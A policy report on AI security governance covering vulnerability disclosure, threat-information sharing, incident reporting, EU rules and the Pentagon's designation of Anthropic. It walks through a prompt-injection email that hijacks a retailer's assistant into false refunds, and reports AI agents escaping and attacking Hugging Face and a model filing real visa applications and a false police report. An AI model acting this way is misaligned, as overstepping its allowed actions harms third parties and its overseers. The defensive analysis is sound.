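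The main American safeguard is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several departments weigh the value of a flaw for spying against the danger of leaving it unrepaired. The government's 2017 charter for the process favours disclosure in most cases. One researcher estimated in Fortune's *Data Sheet Saturday August 20 2016* (2016) that the NSA held only dozens of exploitable flaws, far fewer than his audience had guessed. That estimate is a decade old, and AI may since have made it much easier to collect more.

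Outsiders cannot check how well the process works, because its individual decisions are secret, and the NSA itself serves as its secretariat. The process decides whether the government will disclose a flaw, not what an agency may do with a report while the vendor is still writing a patch. The White House did not say in its launch statement whether the NSA's offensive staff may see Gold Eagle's reports during that time.

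Ordinary disclosure practice provides some protection. If the finder has also told the vendor, the government cannot keep the flaw secret by withholding the report, and CERT/CC's deadline limits the delay. The agency also has less reason to keep a flaw secret if somebody found it with a widely available model, since a rival could find it the same way. But the clearinghouse will also use its own engineers and models to look for flaws, and a vendor may not know about the flaws they find until the government tells it. A written rule that every finding goes to the vendor within a few days, with an outside auditor checking the dates, would be more convincing than a general promise.

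The reports could also leak. A store of unpatched flaws would attract foreign governments and criminals, and Moussouris asks why they would attack a thousand organisations if they could find everything in one place. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* describes a series of intrusions in November 2026, one of which reached some of the Treasury's financial crime systems. It reports no connection to Gold Eagle, and Carnegie Mellon, not the Treasury, runs VINCE. Still, companies may hesitate to hand over details of flaws they have not repaired. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies also want clearer legal protection before they share these details.

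## Sharing threat information among companies and governments

A flaw can go unrepaired for months, and during that time companies can protect themselves only if they know what attackers are doing. For example, a stranger might email the furniture retailer's assistant a paragraph that makes it approve false refunds. If the retailer warned other shops that use the same model, they could block that paragraph the next day.

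Warning other companies is different from notifying a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from an association of large AI developers, defines information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions that helps everyone prevent attacks. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority, within a fixed time, that something has already gone wrong.

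### What companies share, and how they mark it

Companies share indicators, which are specific traces of an attack, such as the hash of a malicious model file or the web address that receives stolen passwords. Software can automatically search a company's logs for thousands of indicators. Companies also share attack methods, such as telling an AI agent that a refund is only a simulation, and accounts of whole incidents, including the damage and what stopped the attack.

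Indicators are the easiest threat information to use, but attackers can easily change them. A file's hash matches only exact copies. The text of an email meant to hijack an AI system becomes outdated even faster, because a language model can reword it in seconds. A description of the attack method stays useful longer, but an engineer has to turn it into a filter or a test.

The speed of a warning therefore matters. Suppose the attacker emails 10 shops a day from a list of 200, and the retailer notices on day 3. If its warning takes 5 days to reach the others, the attacker will have emailed 80 shops, and the remaining 120 can block the email. If lawyers and officials take 15 days to clear the warning, only 20 shops can still benefit. If the attacker rewords the email after 10 days, the faster warning protects about 20 shops before the change, and the slower one arrives too late to protect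 any.

Senders usually mark a warning under the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that tells recipients how far they may pass it on.

| Marking | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual people who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| AMBER | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
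| CLEAR | Anyone |

If the retailer sent the hostile email to the model's developer under AMBER, the developer could test its models against the email, build a filter and warn customers at risk. Under RED, the engineer who received it could not show it to the team that maintains the filters. The retailer could write two versions, a CLEAR one that describes the method and an AMBER one that includes the email's text. The markings have no legal force of their own, so a company that ignores one mainly risks being left out of future sharing, unless it has also signed a confidentiality agreement.

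The protocol does not cover what recipients may do with a warning, so some senders add a second marking, the Permissible Actions Protocol. For example, an engineer who visits the attacker's server to investigate may reveal that somebody has noticed the attack.

### A report under CISA's Playbook

In January 2025 CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a voluntary guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems. The sharing takes place through the agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), in which officials and companies plan defences together. According to CISA, about 150 specialists helped shape the Playbook through two exercises, hosted by Microsoft and the data-labelling company Scale AI.

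To use it, the retailer would first gather what it knows about when the emails arrived, which model and tools the assistant used, how staff noticed the refunds, how much money the retailer lost and what it has tried since. It would attach the emails, remove customers' names and addresses, choose a marking, and send the report to CISA with the name of somebody who can answer questions.

CISA's analysts would check the report and compare it with others. Similar reports from a bank and an airline would suggest a weakness in the model all three share, rather than a problem limited to the retailer that issued the false refunds. The analysts might then contact the developer, warn JCDC partners without naming the retailer, or publish an advisory. Each recipient would search its logs for the emails and, ideally, tell CISA what it found so the next warning could be more precise.

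The Playbook sets out what CISA may do with a report, but it sets no deadline for answering the retailer. The retailer would have spent several hours of staff time, mostly for other people's benefit, and might hear nothing back. CISA said it would update the Playbook regularly, but the January 2025 edition still seems to be current, and there is little public evidence of how many AI incidents companies have reported under it.

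### The American channels

The Playbook is one of several arrangements, and two of those in the table were still plans when officials last described them.

| Channel | Members | Content | Legal basis | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC, under the Playbook | CISA, other agencies and governments, companies that choose to join | Incidents and flaws in AI systems | A 2021 defence law; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects qualifying reports | Playbook published; results mostly not public |
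| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Forum members that signed it | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | A contract among the members | Operating since March 2025 |
| AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) | AI companies and infrastructure operators, as planned | Threats involving AI | A presidential action plan | Draft memo in February 2026, with no launch date |
| ANCHOR-CI council | Government and infrastructure operators, as planned | Joint planning on infrastructure security | Homeland Security's power to set up advisory bodies, presumably | In preparation in February 2026 |

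The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has the clearest record of exchanging information about attacks on models. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's information-sharing agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning, and threats, including attackers' identities and methods. It also covers capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop a biological weapon.

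The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop test datasets and advice on requests that could serve either research or an attack. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress in June that the private channel was still running. But the Forum doesn't report how much members shared, how quickly they shared it or how many flaws they fixed as a result, so outsiders have little way to check how well the sharing works.

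Private sharing among competitors suits jailbreaks, since publishing them would help attackers. The simulation template from the 2026 hijacking contest, which worked on nine models, would have been a good candidate. But a developer outside the Forum could remain exposed to an attack its competitors had already fixed. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other developers of advanced models. The retailer would still depend on its own developer to pass on a warning.

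An AI-ISAC could spread warnings more widely. ISACs are hubs where companies in one sector, such as banking or water supply, exchange warnings with each other and the government. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI version in July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first built around a technology instead of a sector, which makes sense because a hijacked agent could be working for a bank or a hospital. CISA official Nick Andersen said in February 2026 that a draft memo was circulating among agencies. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. The concern is sensible, but it has left most companies that use AI without a hub of their own, and the government does not appear to have announced a launch since.

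ANCHOR-CI is meant to replace the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let officials and infrastructure operators hold closed meetings until the Department of Homeland Security ended it in March 2025. Andersen said ANCHOR-CI would deal explicitly with cybersecurity and could convene groups on particular topics. Such a group could discuss hijacked AI agents in hospitals, for example, but a planning council is too slow to warn others about a malicious email the day it arrives.

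Another proposal would make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this would give the industry access to a range of federal services. It would also make clear which agency developers should contact.

Companies receive government warnings in the meantime. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* describes an FBI notice of 13 November 2026 and a CISA bulletin of 1 December on tools that automate intrusions. Both concern attacks that people carry out with AI, so neither would help the retailer recognise an email targeting its AI assistant.

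### Other countries, and the channel with China

In 2013 the British government launched a platform for registered organisations to exchange threat reports in confidence, which the National Cyber Security Centre later took over. The European Union's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, makes some reports compulsory and also requires member states to let companies share threat information voluntarily. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency has run a scheme since 2011 in which companies sign confidentiality agreements and the agency removes the victim's name before passing on a warning. Japan set up its AI safety institute inside the same agency in 2024, which should make it easier to combine expertise in AI safety and cybersecurity.

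Arrangements for sharing threat information developed around ordinary cyberattacks. Companies and governments can use them unchanged to share the hash of a malicious model file. The arrangements are less suited to emails that hijack AI systems, which also fit poorly into ordinary vulnerability reports.

The United States and China have a narrower arrangement. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold talks on AI, and that the American announcement included a channel for AI incidents. If an escaped agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, a prompt explanation through this channel might keep Chinese officials from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack by the US government. The two countries are less likely to share much technical detail, since earlier that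 month American agencies had accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. Each side would also have to decide how much of the other's explanation to believe, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident.

### What the 2015 Act protects

American companies that share warnings rely heavily on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets them monitor their own systems for threats and exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, even where other laws might forbid it. CNA notes that monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow its rules, exempts the exchange of threat information from antitrust law, and keeps what they give the government out of public records requests. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that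 they know is unrelated to the threat. They generally have to use the Department of Homeland Security's channels, which CISA runs, to be protected from lawsuits when sharing with the government.

The protection covers only the sharing of threat information. If the retailer's assistant leaked customers' addresses, those customers could still sue over the leak, but not merely because the retailer had properly shared the hostile email.

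Congress wrote the Act before attackers began hijacking AI agents, but its definitions are broad. An indicator can describe a way of defeating a security control or of tricking a legitimate user into enabling an attack. A threat must involve an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. The Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Courts do not seem to have settled how these definitions apply to AI models, so the table gives only likely answers.

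| Information | Does the Act probably cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hash of a malicious model file | Yes, because the file attacks the computer that loads it |
| Email that makes an agent leak data | Yes, because it harms confidentiality |
| Poisoned documents and their trigger | Probably, if they show an attempt to corrupt a system |
| Jailbreak that a user tries on their own account | Doubtful, because the user may only be breaking the terms of service |
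| Accounts used for distillation | Uncertain; false identities or stolen keys strengthen the case |
| A model's ability to help make a weapon | Probably not, because an ability is not an attack on a system |

The Forum's agreement therefore covers more than the Act does. Forum members could rely on the Act when sharing information about many threats, but they would need other legal grounds for much of what they share about capabilities, and perhaps about jailbreaks.

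### The December deadline

The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods and has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Information shared before the Act expires stays protected, but a company that wanted to share a new warning after that would have to ask its lawyers which other laws apply.

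The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the bill would also add a definition of AI to the Act, require the government to keep a system for sharing indicators in real time, and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. Defining AI would help, but would not by itself settle whether a jailbreak is a threat.

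The obstacles in the Senate are mostly unrelated to the merits of sharing threat information. A July vote to begin debating the defence bill failed, with Democrats objecting to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall funding. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, says any long renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Repeated short extensions are better than another gap, but they give companies little reason to build sharing programmes that their lawyers may have to suspend in three months.

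### Whether legal risk is the real obstacle

Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Thirty-five business associations argued in a letter of 1 November that defenders need the legal certainty the Act provides to move quickly. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours decentralised solutions, replies that the legal roadblocks "are a myth" and that companies avoid government channels because they get little of value from them.

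The two sides disagree about how an ordinary company decides. Let *b* be what the company expects to gain from sharing, *c* the cost in staff time, *q* the chance that sharing leads to a lawsuit or investigation, and *L* the resulting loss. The company shares if

*b* > *c* + *qL*

Suppose *c* is $2,000, *q* is 0.1% and *L* is $5 million. Sharing then costs $7,000 on average, of which $5,000 is legal risk. A company that expects $4,000 worth of useful warnings in return will share only if the law removes that risk, while one that expects $500 worth won't share even with the Act's protection.

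The Project's evidence suggests that *b* is low for the main government scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which CISA and other participants exchange threat indicators directly between computers. Participation fell 65% from its peak in 2020, to 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024. The total volume of indicators rose in 2024, but one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. Recipients often ignored the indicators because they lacked enough context to act on them safely.

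These figures are a good reason to doubt that renewing the Act would revive the scheme. They are weaker evidence about the Act as a whole, because it also protects companies that warn each other directly, and the scheme's figures do not count those warnings. Companies could have helped test the Act's effect by recording how many warnings they held back or delayed when it lapsed. Even that test would be imperfect, since companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act soon.

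The Project cites a joint statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information do not violate antitrust law. The statement should reassure companies that want to share the hash of a malicious file, but it does not stop private parties from suing, and a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses.

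For AI developers, the antitrust risk of sharing information depends on what they share. A jailbreak reveals little about a company's business plans. Discussing what unreleased models can do might reveal when they will launch, and an agreement to hold models back would directly affect competition. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. Developers' fears seem exaggerated for indicators and jailbreaks but more reasonable for capabilities. The 2015 Act probably gives them little help with sharing information about capabilities.

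Companies also worry about reporting to new government bodies. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the points companies should consider before joining Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

### The turn towards compulsory reports

Sharing schemes don't require companies to disclose incidents, and in 2026 that became harder to defend. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and other developers disclosed further escapes, often weeks or months after they happened. CNA reports that in some cases the developers disclosed them only after independent researchers had found them.

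In October Anthropic disclosed another case, in which one of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. A Polish report, RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, adds that the model reported a fictitious killing to the Philadelphia police and that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September.

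The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump set up on 4 October, responded that developers must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this duty mandatory and a matter of national security but named no penalties, according to RMF24. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a reporting process.

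According to MeriTalk, task force leader Jay Clayton said on 17 October that the group was considering mandatory reporting and that developers are responsible if their products hack a website. The task force's recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation. Until Congress or an agency with the necessary powers makes them a rule, the demand for immediate reports depends mainly on political pressure.

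A duty to report works only if companies expect to be caught when they don't. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost customers, lawsuits and delays, and there is a 20% chance that somebody else will expose it otherwise. A company that cares only about money will report if the penalty for concealment is above $50 million. Independent researchers and victims who share information can make exposure more likely, which lowers the penalty needed. At a 50% chance of exposure, a penalty above $20 million would be enough.

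A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the duty begins only when a company learns of an incident, companies that monitor their agents less will have fewer incidents to report. Anthropic could not have reported the May applications in May, because it had not noticed them. A rule would therefore need to require monitoring and logs, or start the reporting deadline when a competent developer would have noticed the incident.

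The Forum warns against deadlines too short for proper analysis, and against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If telling a rival about a hijack set a deadline for a formal report, a developer might stop telling its rivals. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, but its members would bear the duty, so its advice is partly self-interested. Governments could still allow time for analysis without weakening the duty, for example by asking for a brief notice within a day and a full account a month later.

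It is also unclear who would handle the reports. Geller (2026) notes in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA is missing from the task force and that experts fear the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. The 2015 Act generally protects companies from lawsuits when they share information through Homeland Security's channels, so a separate reporting office might leave them unsure whether the Act protects what they send.

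### The offer to limit liability

In November the task force turned to incentives for companies to share information. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a report by Egypt's Shorouk News that relays Bloomberg, says that at a meeting on 12 November officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. An unnamed official said the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be out of date and could deter companies from sharing important information.

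Accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. CNA, citing a government statement, says officials discussed letting infrastructure operators disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The case for protecting a developer whose agent broke into a power company is weaker than the case for protecting the power company, because the developer may have caused the harm, while a power company that reports an attack is usually a victim.

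Limiting developers' liability makes it less risky for them to be honest about incidents, but it can also weaken their incentive to prevent them. If a developer expects to pay $20 million if an agent escapes, it has good reason to spend $1 million on a safeguard that cuts the risk of escape by ten percentage points, which saves it $2 million on average. If a liability limit reduces the expected payment to $5 million, the same safeguard saves only $500,000 on average, and the developer may skip it. If the limit covered private lawsuits, victims would bear the losses the developer no longer had to pay.

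American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could lower fines for developers that report promptly, keep their reports out of court, and leave victims free to sue using other evidence. A developer that ignored earlier warnings or reported late would lose the benefit.

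The government's other plans make its offer less convincing. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the task force will also be the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The FTC's chairman sits on the Super Intelligence Force while his agency prepares possible legal action against AI companies. A developer might reasonably fear that a frank report would reach both agencies. A federal promise of restraint also would not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

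ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill in Congress that would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. Nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings, and the board could not issue or enforce rules. It could give every developer a reliable account of how an attack worked, but only for the few incidents it chose to examine, and probably long after developers first needed a warning.

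Recommendations that California Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would expand safety incident reporting and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the federal government offered leniency for early reports while California used the same reports to justify a shutdown, lawyers would probably advise developers to tell both governments only what the law required.

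## Guidance, law and government purchasing

Governments also try to get companies to secure AI systems before anything goes wrong. They publish voluntary guidance, support standards that assessors can check compliance with, pass laws that carry fines, and attach conditions to their purchases.

### Four joint documents

Cybersecurity agencies often write their advice together. Four of their documents deal most directly with the AI supply chain.

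| Date | Document | Signatories | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | CISA, Britain's NCSC and agencies from 16 other countries | Advice for providers on design, development, deployment and operation |
| April 2024 | Deploying AI Systems Securely | NSA, CISA, FBI, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain | Advice for organisations that run a system someone else developed |
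| May 2025 | AI Data Security | NSA, CISA, FBI, Australia, New Zealand, Britain | Poisoned data, data that drifts over time, and records of where data came from |
| March 2026 | AI and ML: Supply chain risks and mitigations | Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, NSA | Risks across the whole supply chain, with questions to put to suppliers |

CISA announced the 2023 guidelines as advice for all types of AI system, not just the most advanced, and aimed them mainly at providers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that contributed. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* describes the 2024 document as best practice for externally developed systems, so it would have been more useful to a furniture retailer using such systems.

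CISA signed the first three documents but not the 2026 one, which the NSA was the only American agency to sign. China has signed none of the four, although Chinese developers publish many of the most widely used downloadable models.

### What the 2026 guidance leaves to buyers

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners pair each risk with a question for suppliers, such as how they verify that nobody has compromised a saved model. They advise buyers to require component lists, make sure suppliers report flaws and incidents when they discover them, and keep a register of approved model versions. The revision that NCSC-NZ and the other partners joined added advice on quarantining outside data and testing models' performance.

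The agencies let each organisation decide which measures to prioritise and how to apply them, based on its own risk assessment. They do not set a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of tests or a deadline in days for a supplier to report a flaw. They also warn that it can be hard to verify how well security tools work, and tell users to judge the tools for themselves.

This flexibility makes sense because a hospital has more to lose than a furniture shop, but it is most useful to buyers with specialists. If a supplier answers the question about poisoned data with a paragraph on its "reputable sources", a bank's security team can ask for evidence, while the furniture shop may have nobody who knows what evidence to ask for.

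### How a guideline becomes a test

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI. Its 13 principles contain requirements, marked by "shall", and recommendations, marked by "should". ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification later that year and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but a buyer can cite it in a contract and an assessor can check a product against it.

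The treatment of hashes shows how the wording becomes more exact.

| Stage | Requirement, in substance | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Use hashes or signatures to verify a model | Whether the company has some procedure |
| British code and ETSI standard | Developers shall release hashes for the model components they supply | Whether each component has a published hash |
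| A possible test | Recompute every hash, then change one byte in a copy and try to load it | Whether the hashes match and the software rejects the altered copy |
| A possible contract clause | The buyer may refuse any release that fails the test | Whether the supplier kept its promise |

An assessor should check every release instead of a sample, because a program can do the checking. If a developer had failed to publish hashes for 10% of its releases, a random sample of 20 would miss the problem about 12% of the time.

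Resistance to prompt injection is much harder to turn into a test. A standard could require an agent to withstand a fixed list of attacks, but such a test can badly overrate a system, as Nasr and colleagues' study of the twelve defences showed. The standard could instead require testers to spend 40 hours adapting their attacks to the agent, but two laboratories might then reach different results because one employed more skilled attackers.

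US agencies already use NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, for ordinary computer systems, and NIST is adapting it to AI through overlays. An overlay selects the controls that matter for a particular use and adds detail. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

The catalogue already requires least privilege, for example. An overlay for agents could require that an assistant's account be blocked from issuing refunds above a set limit without a clerk's approval. An assessor could test this by attempting a larger refund. Agencies that already audit these controls would need few new procedures, but a small retailer that has never used the catalogue would have to learn it first.

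### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of these measures compulsory. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

The retailer's customer assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a model that ranked the retailer's job applicants would, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people, not by how easily someone could attack them.

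The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to define what "appropriate" means in practice. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has formally recognised under the Act can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. EN 304 223 came from a different process, so following it does not automatically give a provider that presumption.

The supporting standards ran late, and the EU postponed the duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law.

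Developers of the largest general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the infrastructure that holds them. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

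A common estimate of training computation is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 9 billion parameters, like the one the retailer downloaded, would need about 185 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Training the largest model in the 250-document poisoning study took about 2 × 10²² calculations, roughly one five-hundredth of the threshold. These duties therefore do not apply to most of the small models that companies download and run themselves.

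These rules also do not cover most people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Quantising a model uses far less, so the volunteer who made the retailer's copy would have no duties under these rules.

### Who must report under European law

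The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, has required manufacturers to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026. Its other main duties start in December 2027. The table compares its deadlines with those in the AI Act.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Flaws that attackers are exploiting | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one platform | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available |
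| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Severe incidents affecting a product's security | The same bodies | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| AI Act | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market regulators | Usually 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

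The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models defines "without undue delay" more precisely. Developers that sign it promise to submit a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.

Manufacturers must also tell affected users about exploited flaws and severe incidents, which may help the retailer more than the official reports. But many of the attacks described earlier would not trigger the Cyber Resilience Act. Unit 42 found the NeMo flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it, so NVIDIA would have had no duty to report it. The criminals who uploaded trojans in GGUF models would be unlikely to report themselves, and the Act does not treat a site as a manufacturer merely because it hosts files. An attack like the one on LiteLLM would more clearly trigger the Act, if a company sells the product, because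 the attackers put malicious code into the product's releases.

The Act applies less clearly to a hijacked assistant. It defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness to prompt injection, but the retailer is not a manufacturer, because it runs its assistant without selling it. If the assistant leaked customers' addresses, the retailer would normally have to tell its data protection regulator within 72 hours under older privacy law. A company that sold the same assistant as a program would have a day to decide whether a single email that hijacked it counts as an exploited flaw.

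### How purchasing gives guidance force

A government can require its suppliers to follow guidance without passing a general law. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that voluntary cybersecurity guidance often reappears in contracts, insurance questionnaires and procurement rules. A supplier may then have to produce a component list to win a sale, even though no law requires one.

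The United States has relaxed some existing and proposed supply chain security requirements, while others remain strict. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its requirement for software suppliers to attest to secure practices, and left agencies to choose their own approach. The Commerce Department had proposed that importers and manufacturers of certain connected-vehicle products submit component lists. After companies objected that the lists were sensitive, the department let them certify that they had checked their supply chains and keep the evidence in case officials asked for it. The Food and Drug Administration is stricter. By law, makers of connected medical devices must supply a software component list when they apply for approval, and the agency may refuse an application if the list is deficient.

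Congress has gone further for defence. Its authorisation act for the 2026 financial year directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft, and to build it into contractors' obligations. The act also orders the Pentagon to exclude AI from DeepSeek and certain other companies linked to China. The framework could improve suppliers' security, but a ban by company or country sets no security standard that an excluded supplier could meet to become eligible.

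### The designation of Anthropic

American officials can also exclude a particular supplier. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used two such powers against Anthropic.

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the contracts to allow all lawful uses, and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put that wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

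Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company. Anthropic challenged the resulting designations in two courts.

| | Military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply chain security law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
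| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the whole justification was a four-page memo, which relied on Anthropic having access to Claude after the Pentagon deployed it. The government later conceded that Anthropic had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

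Lin also thought the Pentagon's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it kept negotiating a contract after announcing the designation. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

The Washington court applied the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent tasks the contract allowed. The judges held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why, though they did not doubt the company's good intentions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the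 model and could in theory supply updates that change it. They also attributed the designation to the failed negotiations, not to Anthropic's speech.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* attributes the opposite view to her, probably because a "not" was left out, since that view would give her little reason to dissent.

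The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split between the courts, but not their disagreement about why the Pentagon acted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but two days later Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thought this one would probably succeed, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

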